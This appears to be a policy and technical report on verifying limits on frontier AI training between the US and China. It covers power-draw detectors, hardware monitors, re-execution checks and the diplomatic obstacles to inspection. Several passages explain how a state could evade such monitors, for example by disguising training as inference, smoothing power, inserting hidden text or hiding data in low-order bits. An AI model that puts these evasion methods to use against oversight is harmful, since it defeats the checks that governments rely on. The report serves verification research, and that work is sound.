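Moment-to-moment changes in power can show a verifier much that the total energy does not. A chip that is training a model draws current in a different pattern from one that is answering questions. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of an H200 and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their software distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with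 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not encountered before. The optimiser's update of the weights was particularly easy to recognise.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested four ways of disguising training as inference. Software prepared for disguises in general, but not for the one under test, caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth, a diluted form of LoRA fine-tuning, only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a second test, for the optimiser's updates, raised this to at least 98 per cent.

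Kimpson taught the software only what permitted work looks like, so that it raises an alarm at anything else and nobody has to anticipate disguises. In a test with one H200 and a small language model, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the result depends on the recordings of permitted work used to teach it. When they included a small amount of training, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign that it had failed. Inspectors would therefore have to be sure that no training takes place while they make the recordings, and later test the monitor with known training. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, and harmless scientific calculations set it off almost continuously.

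Putting a sensor on every chip would require millions of devices worldwide. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a single meter for a whole building could detect. In a large training run, the chips calculate together at high power, then use less while they exchange gradients, and this cycle repeats roughly once a second. Its frequency drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the paper uses a method from sonar for tracking a changing frequency.

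In simulations where nobody tried to hide training, the tracker found at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 per cent of honest cases. It needs only two readings a second. The team also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step worked, hiding training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods. Over a day, the tracker still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small training experiments, this variation increased the computing needed to reach the same model quality by 93 to 267 per cent.

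These figures come from a simulated data centre whose declared work was inference. If the Prover has instead declared a training run, the Verifier already expects to see the rhythm of training, and would have to find a second, probably weaker rhythm beside it. The smallest hidden run that Kimpson and colleagues set out to test took up a fifth of the load, whereas the 5,000 chips in the accounting example are a twentieth of the cluster. The simulated honest data centre also contained several small training runs, so the tracker's alarm threshold allowed for them.

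Batteries or other equipment that smooths the power supply could weaken the signal, and a large enough store of energy could remove it. Data centre operators have a legitimate reason to smooth the load, because sudden swings can strain the electricity grid. The parties might have to place the meter between the batteries and the chips, or limit the amount of smoothing.

More detailed sensor readings expose more secrets. A building's power readings show when large jobs start, stop or fail, and how long a training step takes. Measurements close to a chip can reveal much more. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* cites research in which outsiders used magnetic signals from GPUs to work out a model's architecture and settings. A Prover would therefore want the detailed readings to stay inside the building and only alarms to go to the Verifier.

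### Adding hardware around the chips

Some proposals would put the monitoring equipment much closer to the chips. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a family of designs that Petrie and Aarne described in a three-part series in 2025. In Baker and colleagues' summary, a device that both sides have examined intercepts the data passing between chips and checks it against the Prover's declarations. Earlier versions emphasised a sealed server that would stop working if it detected a violation, but such a server carries the same risk of sabotage as other enforcement hardware. Some versions could be added to existing servers, while those that monitor the most activity would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the AI chips.

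Petrie also proposed a memory chiplet, a small piece of silicon that would monitor traffic between an AI chip and its memory. Weights and training data normally pass through this memory, so the chiplet could observe work that never leaves a server. However, the memory sits in the same package as the AI chip, so owners could not easily add the chiplet to chips they already have. The chiplet would also have access to the Prover's most sensitive data, and both sides would need to be certain what it records and where the records go.

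Tamper-proof enclosures would protect either kind of device, or ordinary servers with sensors attached. An enclosure is meant to stop the Prover from rewiring the chips to bypass the monitor. It reveals almost nothing about the work inside it, but it would complicate repairs.

None of the three seems to have been ready for large-scale use in 2026. The memory chiplet appeared in a workshop paper in June 2025. That year, Baker and colleagues still listed designing and manufacturing tamper-proof enclosures as an open task. A year later, Cankaya and colleagues described both the chiplet and the enclosures as proposed solutions, and cited TamperSec, a venture working on physical protection for AI hardware.

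### Limiting what the chips can do together

The parties could also make large secret runs impractical by limiting the connections between groups of chips. A model with two trillion weights produces about four terabytes of gradients at each step. If the only link between two halves of a cluster carried one gigabyte a second, sending the gradients across once would take more than an hour, and three million steps would take about 380 years. Each half could still train a model on its own, so the groups would have to be small. In Shavit's example, 1,000 chips would need about four years to reach the forbidden amount of computing.

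The limit works only if training depends on frequent exchanges between the groups, so training methods that let distant groups communicate less often make it less effective. A declared run that needs the whole cluster would also require an exemption, and the Verifier would have to make sure that no secret job used the faster links at the same time.

Scher and Thiergart describe restricting network traffic to one direction. Some chips would hold a model's early layers and others the later ones, and data could flow only forwards. The model could then answer questions, but it could not be trained in the usual way because gradients have to travel backwards. This restriction would probably require custom network equipment, and it is unclear whether a Prover could get around it.

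Traffic patterns inside a server are less informative. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a system for classifying work by these patterns could be ready in less than a year, but doubted that it would distinguish training from inference, since both benefit from fast links within a server. They also considered the number of chips in a job a weak clue, because a state can split a large job into several that look harmless.

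A fixed limit on each link reveals little beyond the cluster's layout. But if the Prover has to request faster links for particular jobs, the Verifier would learn from those requests how many chips each job uses and when it begins.

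## Do the checks still fit the way frontier models are trained?

Most schemes for checking a training run assume that one model learns from a fixed set of text in one data centre. Developers of the largest models now also train models on their own attempts, use only part of the model for each token, spread training over several sites, and build on existing models. Each of these practices changes what the Prover can commit to or what the Verifier can repeat.

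### How much training is reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores its answers, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In June 2025, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pre-training. By January 2026, the firm reported that the labs were concentrating on giving it more computing power (Kourabi and Patel, 2026).

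It is unclear how much training computation now goes to reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes a manager at Scale AI, a contractor to several large developers. The manager said reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. That figure is a share of Scale AI's work, not of computation. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by a marketing agency, claims that frontier labs now use more computation after pre-training than during it. Its clearest example, reported second-hand, comes from Cursor, a programming-software company that trained its Composer 1.5 model further from an existing base. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still considered pre-training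 the largest single block of computation.

Pre-training and later training both matter for a model's abilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the commentator thezvi, concludes from OpenAI's data that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training, but that pre-training has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

Reinforcement learning also takes more chip time than its operation count suggests, because generating text one token at a time leaves a chip idle for much of the run. Epoch AI, a research organisation, assumes in its cost estimates that chips reach 5 to 20 per cent of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 per cent in pre-training. The extra chip time makes weight snapshots more effective. In Shavit's example, a forbidden run needed about 4,030 chips at full speed for a year. At 10 per cent of full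 speed, it would occupy 40,300 of the Prover's 100,000 chips, and the Verifier would need five inspections a year instead of 60.

Compute accounting becomes less precise, however. If a declared run operated at 10 per cent of peak speed but might have reached 20 per cent, half of the cluster's time is unexplained.

### Committing to a run that writes its own data

Baker and colleagues note that fixing a random data order in advance does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates the attempts it learns from during training.

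The Prover can instead commit to whatever determines the attempts:

- the starting weights
- the tasks and the environments in which the model works on them, such as a copy of a software project with a missing feature
- the grader, which scores the attempts
- the sampling settings and a master seed, from which the software derives a seed for each attempt
- the reference model, if the training method penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version

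With exact arithmetic, these commitments allow only one result for each attempt. A Prover who could choose the seeds could instead generate a million attempts at a task and log only the one that suited it. The declared model would have written every logged attempt, but the selection would steer the training in a direction the log didn't reveal. The Prover could also try many master seeds before committing to one, so the Verifier should contribute a random number. Baker and colleagues point out that a value supplied by the Verifier also proves that the Prover produced the output after receiving the value.

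Some training environments are hard to commit to. Dwarkesh, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that training works best where thousands of copies of a model can practise in a deterministic simulator that developers can replay. A live online shop would block all those copies, so developers build replicas of common websites and applications, which takes a lot of labour. A Verifier could hash and rerun these replicas too. If the model practises on the live internet, the Verifier has to accept the recorded replies.

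A grader that follows a fixed rule, such as running tests on code, is one more file to hash and rerun. If the grader is a trained model, its own training needs a record too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore recommend extending their proofs first to mathematics and programming tasks with fixed rules. The Verifier can also inspect the tasks and the grader to see what the model was learning to do. A grader that rewards successful break-ins is easier to recognise than a few forbidden passages among trillions of tokens.

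### Did the declared model write the text?

A Prover could insert text from a forbidden model and label it as the declared model's own attempts. The weight updates would still follow correctly from the log, so the Verifier must check the text as well as the updates.

Checking a model's output by generating the text again often fails, because the same prompt can produce different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times, without any deliberate randomness, and gave 80 different answers. The paper's method, Token-DiFR, allows for such differences.

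A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. In a common sampling method, the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A checker with the same seed can recreate the random numbers. It runs the finished text through the model and calculates for each position

$$\delta=\max_i(\ell_i+Tg_i)-(\ell_c+Tg_c)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the checker's score for token $i$, $g_i$ is the random number for that token, $T$ is the temperature (which sets the amount of randomness), and $c$ is the token in the Prover's log. If the checker would also have picked $c$, δ is zero. Suppose the checker's totals are 7.31 for "river", 7.30 for "lake" and 4.10 for "bank". Rounding could explain a log that contains "lake", where δ is 0.01, but hardly one that contains "bank", where δ is 3.21. The checker caps very large values, averages δ over many tokens, and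 compares the result with a threshold taken from honest runs. It can process the whole text at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each configuration. The honest runs used different chips and software, and each faulty run changed one setting. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly between the Prover and the checker. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a faulty batch of text scores worse than an honest one, where 1 is perfect. They considered only thresholds that wrongly reject at most 1 per cent of honest batches.

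The method detected weights rounded to four bits with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. For the two models with 8 billion weights, it took 100 to 500 tokens to detect a wrong seed. It typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that the stored results for earlier tokens had been rounded to eight bits.

The wrong-seed result is the most relevant to reinforcement learning. Text from another source should match the expected random choices no better than text sampled with the wrong seed, so an inserted attempt of several hundred tokens should be detectable if the Verifier checks it. But Karvonen and colleagues did not test inserted text or speculative decoding, a common shortcut in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to confirm.

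The other method, Activation-DiFR, has the Prover save a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal signals. It detected four-bit rounding from only two tokens. But a Prover could produce a valid fingerprint by running the declared model on any text, so this method would miss inserted attempts. Both methods require the weights, which the Prover would open only in a trusted cluster.

Exact replay would be a stricter test. At the 0.1 bits of hidden data per token that Cankaya and colleagues estimated for a tolerant checker, an attempt of 10,000 tokens could carry 1,000 bits. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to exact replay and a remedy for each:

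| Obstacle | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Deliberate randomness | Record all seeds |
| Results that depend on other texts in the batch | Replay the whole batch |
| Rounding that depends on the order of operations | Use whole numbers or fully deterministic hardware |
| Numbers too large for their format | Let them wrap around, as on a clock |
| Different rounding rules in divisions | Agree on one rule |
| Hardware faults | Repeat calculations that give large discrepancies |

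They call the remedies relatively straightforward but report no tests of the full set. They also consider hardware faults very rare, citing studies that found up to 30 memory errors per billion hours of device operation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect silent errors in training at a rate at least hundreds of times as high.

Proving every attempt cryptographically would take far too long. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needs 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion weights, so proving an attempt of 10,000 tokens would take 306 days.

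### Models that use only some of their weights

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain separate blocks of weights called experts. For each token, a small network called a router scores the experts and picks the few with the highest scores. Kimi K2, for example, has about one trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion for each token.

Routing tokens to experts makes rounding differences more serious. If two experts score 0.5001 and 0.4999, a rounding difference can send the token to the other expert, which has different weights. Some systems also divert tokens when an expert is busy, so the result for one text depends on which other texts the chips are processing at the same time. Replaying whole batches solves this, but the Prover then has to store and open the other texts too.

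Karvonen and colleagues observed the effect in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. The standard Token-DiFR score could reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when hardware and software matched, but not when the honest runs included a different type of chip from the checker's. The fingerprints needed 7.25 bytes per token on different chips, compared with 0.28 on matching ones, to detect eight-bit rounding of stored results with an AUC of 0.999. One widely used program produced differences about as large as those from eight-bit rounding, so they left it out of their main set of honest runs. Two governments would have to agree on which programs count as honest.

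The Prover could log which experts handled each token. A checker could follow the recorded route and test only whether the chosen experts' scores were within rounding error of the highest scores. The zero-knowledge design would need a commitment to the routes at every step, a way to prove each selection and a fixed rule for ties. Matching the Prover's records to network traffic also becomes harder, because the routes determine which data travels between chips.

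Routing also complicates limits on computation. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use. Training on 12 trillion tokens therefore takes 2.3×10²⁴ operations if the model uses 32 billion weights per token, and 7.2×10²⁵ if it uses all of its one trillion weights. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would allow the first run and forbid the second, even though the two models could be the same size. A Prover might declare eight experts per token and use 16, so the Verifier needs the routes to check the count.

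### One run at several sites

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that frontier training increasingly spans several data centres. Waiting for distant chips at every step wastes time, so each site may train on its own for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their weights. Or the sites may send updates asynchronously, as soon as each one is ready. A site may then calculate an update from weights that are out of date, and the result depends on the order the updates arrive in. The same happens in reinforcement learning when some chips keep generating attempts with old weights while others train.

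A checker can still repeat a segment of the run if the log records the order of the updates and which version of the weights was used for each update or attempt. Without those records, even an honest run could fail the check.

Long-distance links create a separate problem because the zero-knowledge design assumes that the Verifier can observe every link between servers, but different organisations may control parts of a long-distance connection. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also leave open how to reconcile records from sites whose clocks disagree, and how to make the method work even if some sites submit false hashes.

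Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway mainly for answers to customers. When a training run spans several sites, the weights or updates also have to pass through it regularly. If the checker ignores the last bit of each number, one transfer of a model with two trillion weights can hide 250 gigabytes. A secret one-terabyte model could leave in four transfers, so the checker needs to replay these transfers exactly.

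A run split between countries could also evade a limit. Two halves of 6×10²⁵ operations are each below a limit of 10²⁶, but together they exceed it. The Verifier therefore needs the total for the whole run. Both sites should also record a hash of every update they exchange, so that one site's records can confirm the other's. If one country refuses inspection, nobody can reproduce the updates from that country.

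### Models built from other models

A record of fine-tuning shows how a model changed, but not who trained the original or on what. Baker and colleagues suggest an "origin constraint", under which any model in large-scale use must have a declared training history. If the original is a public model without such a history, the Verifier can confirm which weights the Prover started from but has to estimate the computation used to train them.

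Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights. A checker can repeat the averaging quickly, but each parent model needs its own record. To calculate the total computation, the Verifier must count a shared ancestor only once. Suppose a base model took 5×10²⁵ operations, and the Prover trains two versions of it for another 10²⁵ each before merging them. The total is 7×10²⁵. Adding the two full histories would count the base model twice and give 12×10²⁵.

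Distillation is harder to trace because the student model learns from text generated by a stronger teacher, and no weights pass between them. A Prover could train a forbidden model on a hidden cluster, use it to generate the training text for a permitted model, and declare that text as purchased data, while keeping an accurate log of the permitted run.

If the Prover declares the teacher, the Verifier can use the same tests it uses for attempts in reinforcement learning. Otherwise, it has to investigate where the text came from. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover show where a passage appears in a large public dataset, name the third party that supplied it, or provide the program that generated it. They acknowledge that a cheat could compromise these sources, for instance by planting messages in a public dataset.

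The table shows how these practices affect each scheme:

| Scheme | Reinforcement learning | Mixture of experts | Several sites | Models built on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | Works with logged seeds and weight versions | Needs logged routes or whole batches | Needs every site's updates | Needs a log for each ancestor |
| Data committed in advance | Works for tasks, fails for attempts | Works | Works | Fails to reveal a secret teacher |
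| Weight snapshots | Work | Work | Need every site to take part | Need a log for each ancestor |
| Enclave certificates | Can cover attempts as the model writes them | Work | Need trusted chips at every site | Can link ancestors, but miss a secret teacher |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Open problem | Open problem | Open problem | Can build on a proven ancestor |
| Gateway | Works at one site | Works | Needs exact replay of transfers | Records what arrives, not who made it |
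| Compute accounting | Leaves larger gaps | Needs the number of weights in use | Needs totals from every site | Needs totals for all ancestors |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that they can extend their design to cover the first three practices without redesigning it, but the additions this requires are still open research problems.

### A chain of records across two sites

Suppose a Prover pre-trains a model at site A on 12 trillion tokens. Like Kimi K2, the model has one trillion weights and uses 32 billion per token. Site B then trains it by reinforcement learning for 10,000 steps, each with 10,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens. The Verifier needs these records:

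1. Site A commits to its data, settings and starting weights, logs the run, and ends with a hash of the finished weights, $h_A$.
2. The gateways at both sites record the transfer. The contents that left A and arrived at B must both give $h_A$.
3. Before it starts training, site B commits to $h_A$ as its starting point and to the tasks, environments, grader and sampling settings. The Verifier contributes to the master seed.
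4. At every step, site B commits to the new weights and to all the attempts. Each attempt comes with its task, seed, weight version, routes and score.
5. Site B commits to the final weights, $h_B$. Any later test or use of the model must match this hash.

Comparing the hashes takes little compute, so the Verifier can check every link and run the other checks on a sample. At site A, it has a trusted cluster repeat some training segments. At site B, it could pick 300 steps and ten attempts from each. The trusted cluster tests whether the declared version of the model generated each attempt, reruns the grader, and repeats a sample of the weight updates.

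If one attempt in a thousand is false and the false ones are spread evenly, 3,000 checks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If the Prover concentrates the false attempts in 1 per cent of the steps, where they make up a tenth of the attempts, the chance falls to 86 per cent. Picking the 3,000 attempts independently would keep it at 95 per cent, but the cluster would have to load about 2,600 versions of the weights instead of 300. At two terabytes per version, it would load 5.2 petabytes instead of 0.6.

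The Prover must be able to produce any version of the weights the Verifier picks. Storing the weights from all 10,000 steps takes 20 petabytes, which would cost about €360,000 at the hard-drive prices Cankaya and colleagues used.

A missing record would let the Prover cheat. Without the second record, the Prover could start the reinforcement learning from a different model. Without the Verifier's contribution to the seed, the Prover could try master seeds until one produced the attempts it wanted. Without the last record, it could continue training after the inspection and use the result.

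Pre-training takes about 2.3×10²⁴ operations in this example. Reinforcement learning takes about 2.6×10²³, counting two operations per weight in use to generate each token and six to learn from it. If site A were in a country that refused inspection, the Verifier could still check everything from $h_A$ onwards, but 90 per cent of the computation used to train the model would be unverified.

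## Would rival states accept each other's checks?

A verification scheme needs both governments' agreement, and they may disagree about how much checking is enough. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each government made a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

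The United States and China would start talks on AI verification with little trust. The Straits Times reports in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that on 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. China called the accusation groundless. It also objects to American export controls on chips, which Washington tightened again in November.

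### Why more assurance can make agreement harder

Daley considers an agreement under which both countries would declare in advance every training run above a certain amount of computation and let monitors follow it. The aim is to give each side warning of what the other is building, so neither has to stop. Daley argues that even this modest agreement could get caught in a loop:

1. The Verifier asks for enough access to confirm that the Prover is complying. The same access shows how quickly the Prover can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.
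2. The Prover fears spying and restricts the access.
3. The Verifier is left with some doubt. Opponents of the agreement at home present every conceivable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it.
4. To win them over, the Verifier's government demands more intrusive checks, and the Prover's fear of spying grows.

Opponents of a nuclear test ban may have had a real technical point, because a country can muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. They assumed that this would be easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it was and what would happen to a country that was caught. The science narrowed the range of reasonable opinions but did not settle how much risk to accept.

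Better monitoring technology can make a Prover less willing to sign an agreement. Software that can find a forbidden run in power readings can also use them to work out a laboratory's schedule, especially if it combines them with satellite images, job advertisements and publications. The Verifier can also keep the readings and analyse them years later with better software, so the Prover has to consider what its data might reveal in future.

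Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is for the monitoring system to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and for the Prover to be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The gateway of Cankaya and colleagues partly meets this standard, though the number and timing of its hashes still reveal some information. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that a whole monitoring system could do the same against a hostile state.

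### Can confidential computing and several layers break the loop?

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They think states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, although some would require major investment. To reconcile proof with secrecy, they propose computing on secret data and releasing only the result. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise argues that such techniques would let the United States and China check each other's compliance without revealing their secrets.

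Chinese writers have made similar arguments. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on Tsinghua University's website, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. So far it can do this for narrow claims, such as a test score, but not for a frontier training run. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that confidential computing already works on a limited scale for low-sensitivity work, but that extremely sensitive work will require serious investment in secure data centres and equipment.

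These methods weaken the first link in Daley's loop because the Verifier needs to see much less. They leave open who may ask the questions, how many answers are safe to give, and how much remaining doubt a parliament will tolerate.

Baker and colleagues rely on redundancy. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that a cheat would have to get past all of them. If three independent checks would each detect a violation 70 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one does is

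$$1-0.3^3=0.973$$

No single check then has to be perfect, so the parties could leave out the most intrusive ones. But the checks may not be fully independent. If a single trick, such as moving the run to a hidden cluster, has a one-in-ten chance of defeating all three, the probability of detection falls to 88 per cent.

More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of the three checks wrongly flags an honest Prover in 2 per cent of months, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is 52 per cent. Every layer also gives the Verifier another set of data to combine with the rest. Several layers make cheating harder to hide, but the parties will need a good way to deal with doubtful results.

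### Who decides when the result is unclear?

An alarm from a good detector can still leave the Verifier unsure. Suppose the Verifier thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the Prover is cheating. Its test catches 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest Provers. If the test raises an alarm, the probability that the Prover is cheating is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.9}{0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.05}=0.49$$

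The Verifier would then want a closer look, and the Prover might refuse. How strongly a refusal points to guilt depends on how often an honest government would refuse. The table continues the example and assumes that 90 per cent of cheats would refuse an inspection after an alarm:

| Share of honest governments that would refuse | Chance that a government that refuses is cheating |
|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 59 per cent |
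| 30 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 99 per cent |

Confidential methods would help even when the Prover rejects them, because its refusal would be stronger evidence that it had not complied. Many honest governments would refuse an inspection that exposed a military programme in the same building, so that refusal proves little. An honest government has hardly any reason to refuse an inspection that can reveal almost nothing except whether it complied.

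The parties also need someone to decide whether an inspection goes ahead. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though it may shield unrelated secrets from the inspectors. The organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote. In an agreement between two countries, neither can be outvoted, so if both had to approve every inspection, the accused country could block it.

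In Daley's design, a jointly governed technical secretariat compares records of chip use with inventories and other evidence, and asks for access when something looks wrong. The parties agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences, which could range from extra inspections to suspending access to each other's markets. *How to Catch a GPU* ends its analysis once a violation has been detected and does not specify a response that would deter cheating.

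The procedure also has to be quick. Daley warns that if the Verifier detects a forbidden run only after the Prover has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. Snapshot inspections and re-execution in a trusted cluster could each take about a month. If an agreement is meant to provide early warning, the parties would have to start checking during training and set deadlines for answering a challenge.

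### Checks that need no new technology

Three of Baker and colleagues' six layers rely on people. One is whistleblower programmes, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists as a verification mechanism. It describes them as a way for employees to vouch credibly for their employers' claims. Inspectors could also interview staff, and intelligence agencies could look for signs of secret work without needing the Prover's consent.

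Interviews and intelligence gathering would matter most in an early agreement, because governments already know how to do them, while many of the technical schemes are still designs or prototypes. People can also reveal things that no device on a declared cluster would show, such as a second cluster or an order to falsify records. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* recommends combining the technical schemes with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

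The more people know about a forbidden training run, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If 200 people know and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87 per cent. But a government would choose those 200 people carefully. If each has only a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting the run, the chance of at least one report falls to 18 per cent. Both figures assume that people decide independently, but fear or loyalty could keep the whole group quiet.

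An engineer who tells a rival state about a government programme may be prosecuted as a spy. The parties would have to promise to protect people who report to the verification body, and make that promise credible in both countries. Otherwise, whistleblowing would mostly expose violations in whichever country treats dissenters less harshly. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies publicly called for the US government to prepare for international coordination, but signing an open letter is much safer than revealing a secret programme.

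Interviews work best if inspectors question several people separately and compare their accounts. They could ask when the run stopped for repairs or why the team changed the data, and check the answers against the training log. The Prover can coach its staff or insist on having an official in the room. It also has good reason to worry about leaks, since an engineer who explains why a run failed may also reveal how the team fixed it.

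Intelligence is also hard to use in a public dispute, because an agency convinced that a rival is cheating may be unable to show its evidence without exposing a source. The rival can then call the accusation a fabrication, and neutral countries may not know whom to believe. A rival could also plant a false informant, either to provoke a pointless inspection or to make the other side distrust its real sources. Agencies could still use their information to choose which sites to inspect, and let the inspectors collect evidence that both sides can examine.

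### What researchers in the two countries propose

On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by 12 authors, including American and Chinese researchers. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation to explore how far the two countries could verify each other's commitments. They want governments to turn broad AI safety goals into specific claims that somebody can check.

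Shih and colleagues divide the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and regard these as complementary. Audits and inspections would presumably belong to the first group, cryptographic proofs to the second, and monitored chips, cables and power supplies to the third. The countries could start with the methods that are ready and add others as the technology improves. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and call for more research, testing and discussions with public authorities and industry to find arrangements acceptable to both sides.

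The United States and China would both need to trust the verification technology. If American engineers design a device alone and hand China the finished product, Chinese engineers have to search it for hidden functions. Developing it together would let each side follow the design from the start, although joint work also carries risks. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) considered whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They concluded that verification mechanisms may be a suitable area for rivals to work on together.

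Daley recommends joint tests before either government commits to a negotiating position. Scientists from several countries spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI changes too fast for that timetable, so Daley proposes short rounds of tests, perhaps starting with unofficial or parallel national exercises. The tests would measure what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

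Some results would have to stay secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could guide evaders and that others could misuse the mechanisms. Daley suggests giving the sensitive assessments to a panel that both sides trust, which would publish its conclusions and their uncertainty but not its methods. This will not help if they do not trust the panel.

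Informal contacts have helped bring about official agreements before. Retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan, who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, says years of quiet discussion made possible the 2024 agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons (KPBS, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, 2026). But that agreement was a statement of principle and did not require either side to open a data centre to inspectors.

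### What the governments have agreed

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that neither has any means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan regards them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation.

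US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices in November for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He did not name verification of training runs as a topic. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether a separate session of the dialogue took place that month.

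Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

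Checks on training would do little to verify a promise to keep a human in the decision, because an army could remove the human without changing the model's weights or the training transcript.

Even the incident channel needs rules that do not yet exist. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, notes that no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government.

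China has more regulatory power but divides it among several agencies. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, the analyst Poe Zhao explains in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express). However, no outside evaluator has a right to stay inside a laboratory while it trains a model. Delo adds that some Chinese agencies lack technical expertise, and that many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to company models.

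Both governments would need stronger domestic oversight before they could answer for their companies in an agreement. Each would also have to convince the other that this oversight was genuine, a problem that *How to Catch a GPU* explicitly leaves out.

### Who is paying for verification?

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together to build the technical capacity for verification. This would let work begin before the two rivals agree on any limits.

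The public institutes have small budgets for such a task. Delo puts the annual budget of CAISI, the US Commerce Department's main AI testing body, at 15 million dollars and that of the UK's AI Security Institute at almost 90 million. Both have many duties besides verification. CAISI could buy 500 chips to take apart if it spent its entire budget on them at 30,000 dollars each. If a manufacturer had altered one chip in a thousand, that sample would have only a 39 per cent chance of containing an altered one.

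Private grants have supported some of the hardware research, but Baker and colleagues reported amounts of only a few million dollars. The trials of confidential testing by Google DeepMind and Pour Demain show that parts of the technology work between organisations that want to cooperate. A trial between American and Chinese laboratories would be a much better test of whether rivals would accept it. The laboratories could start with a small public model, so neither side would reveal a secret if the equipment leaked.

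### The case against expecting an agreement

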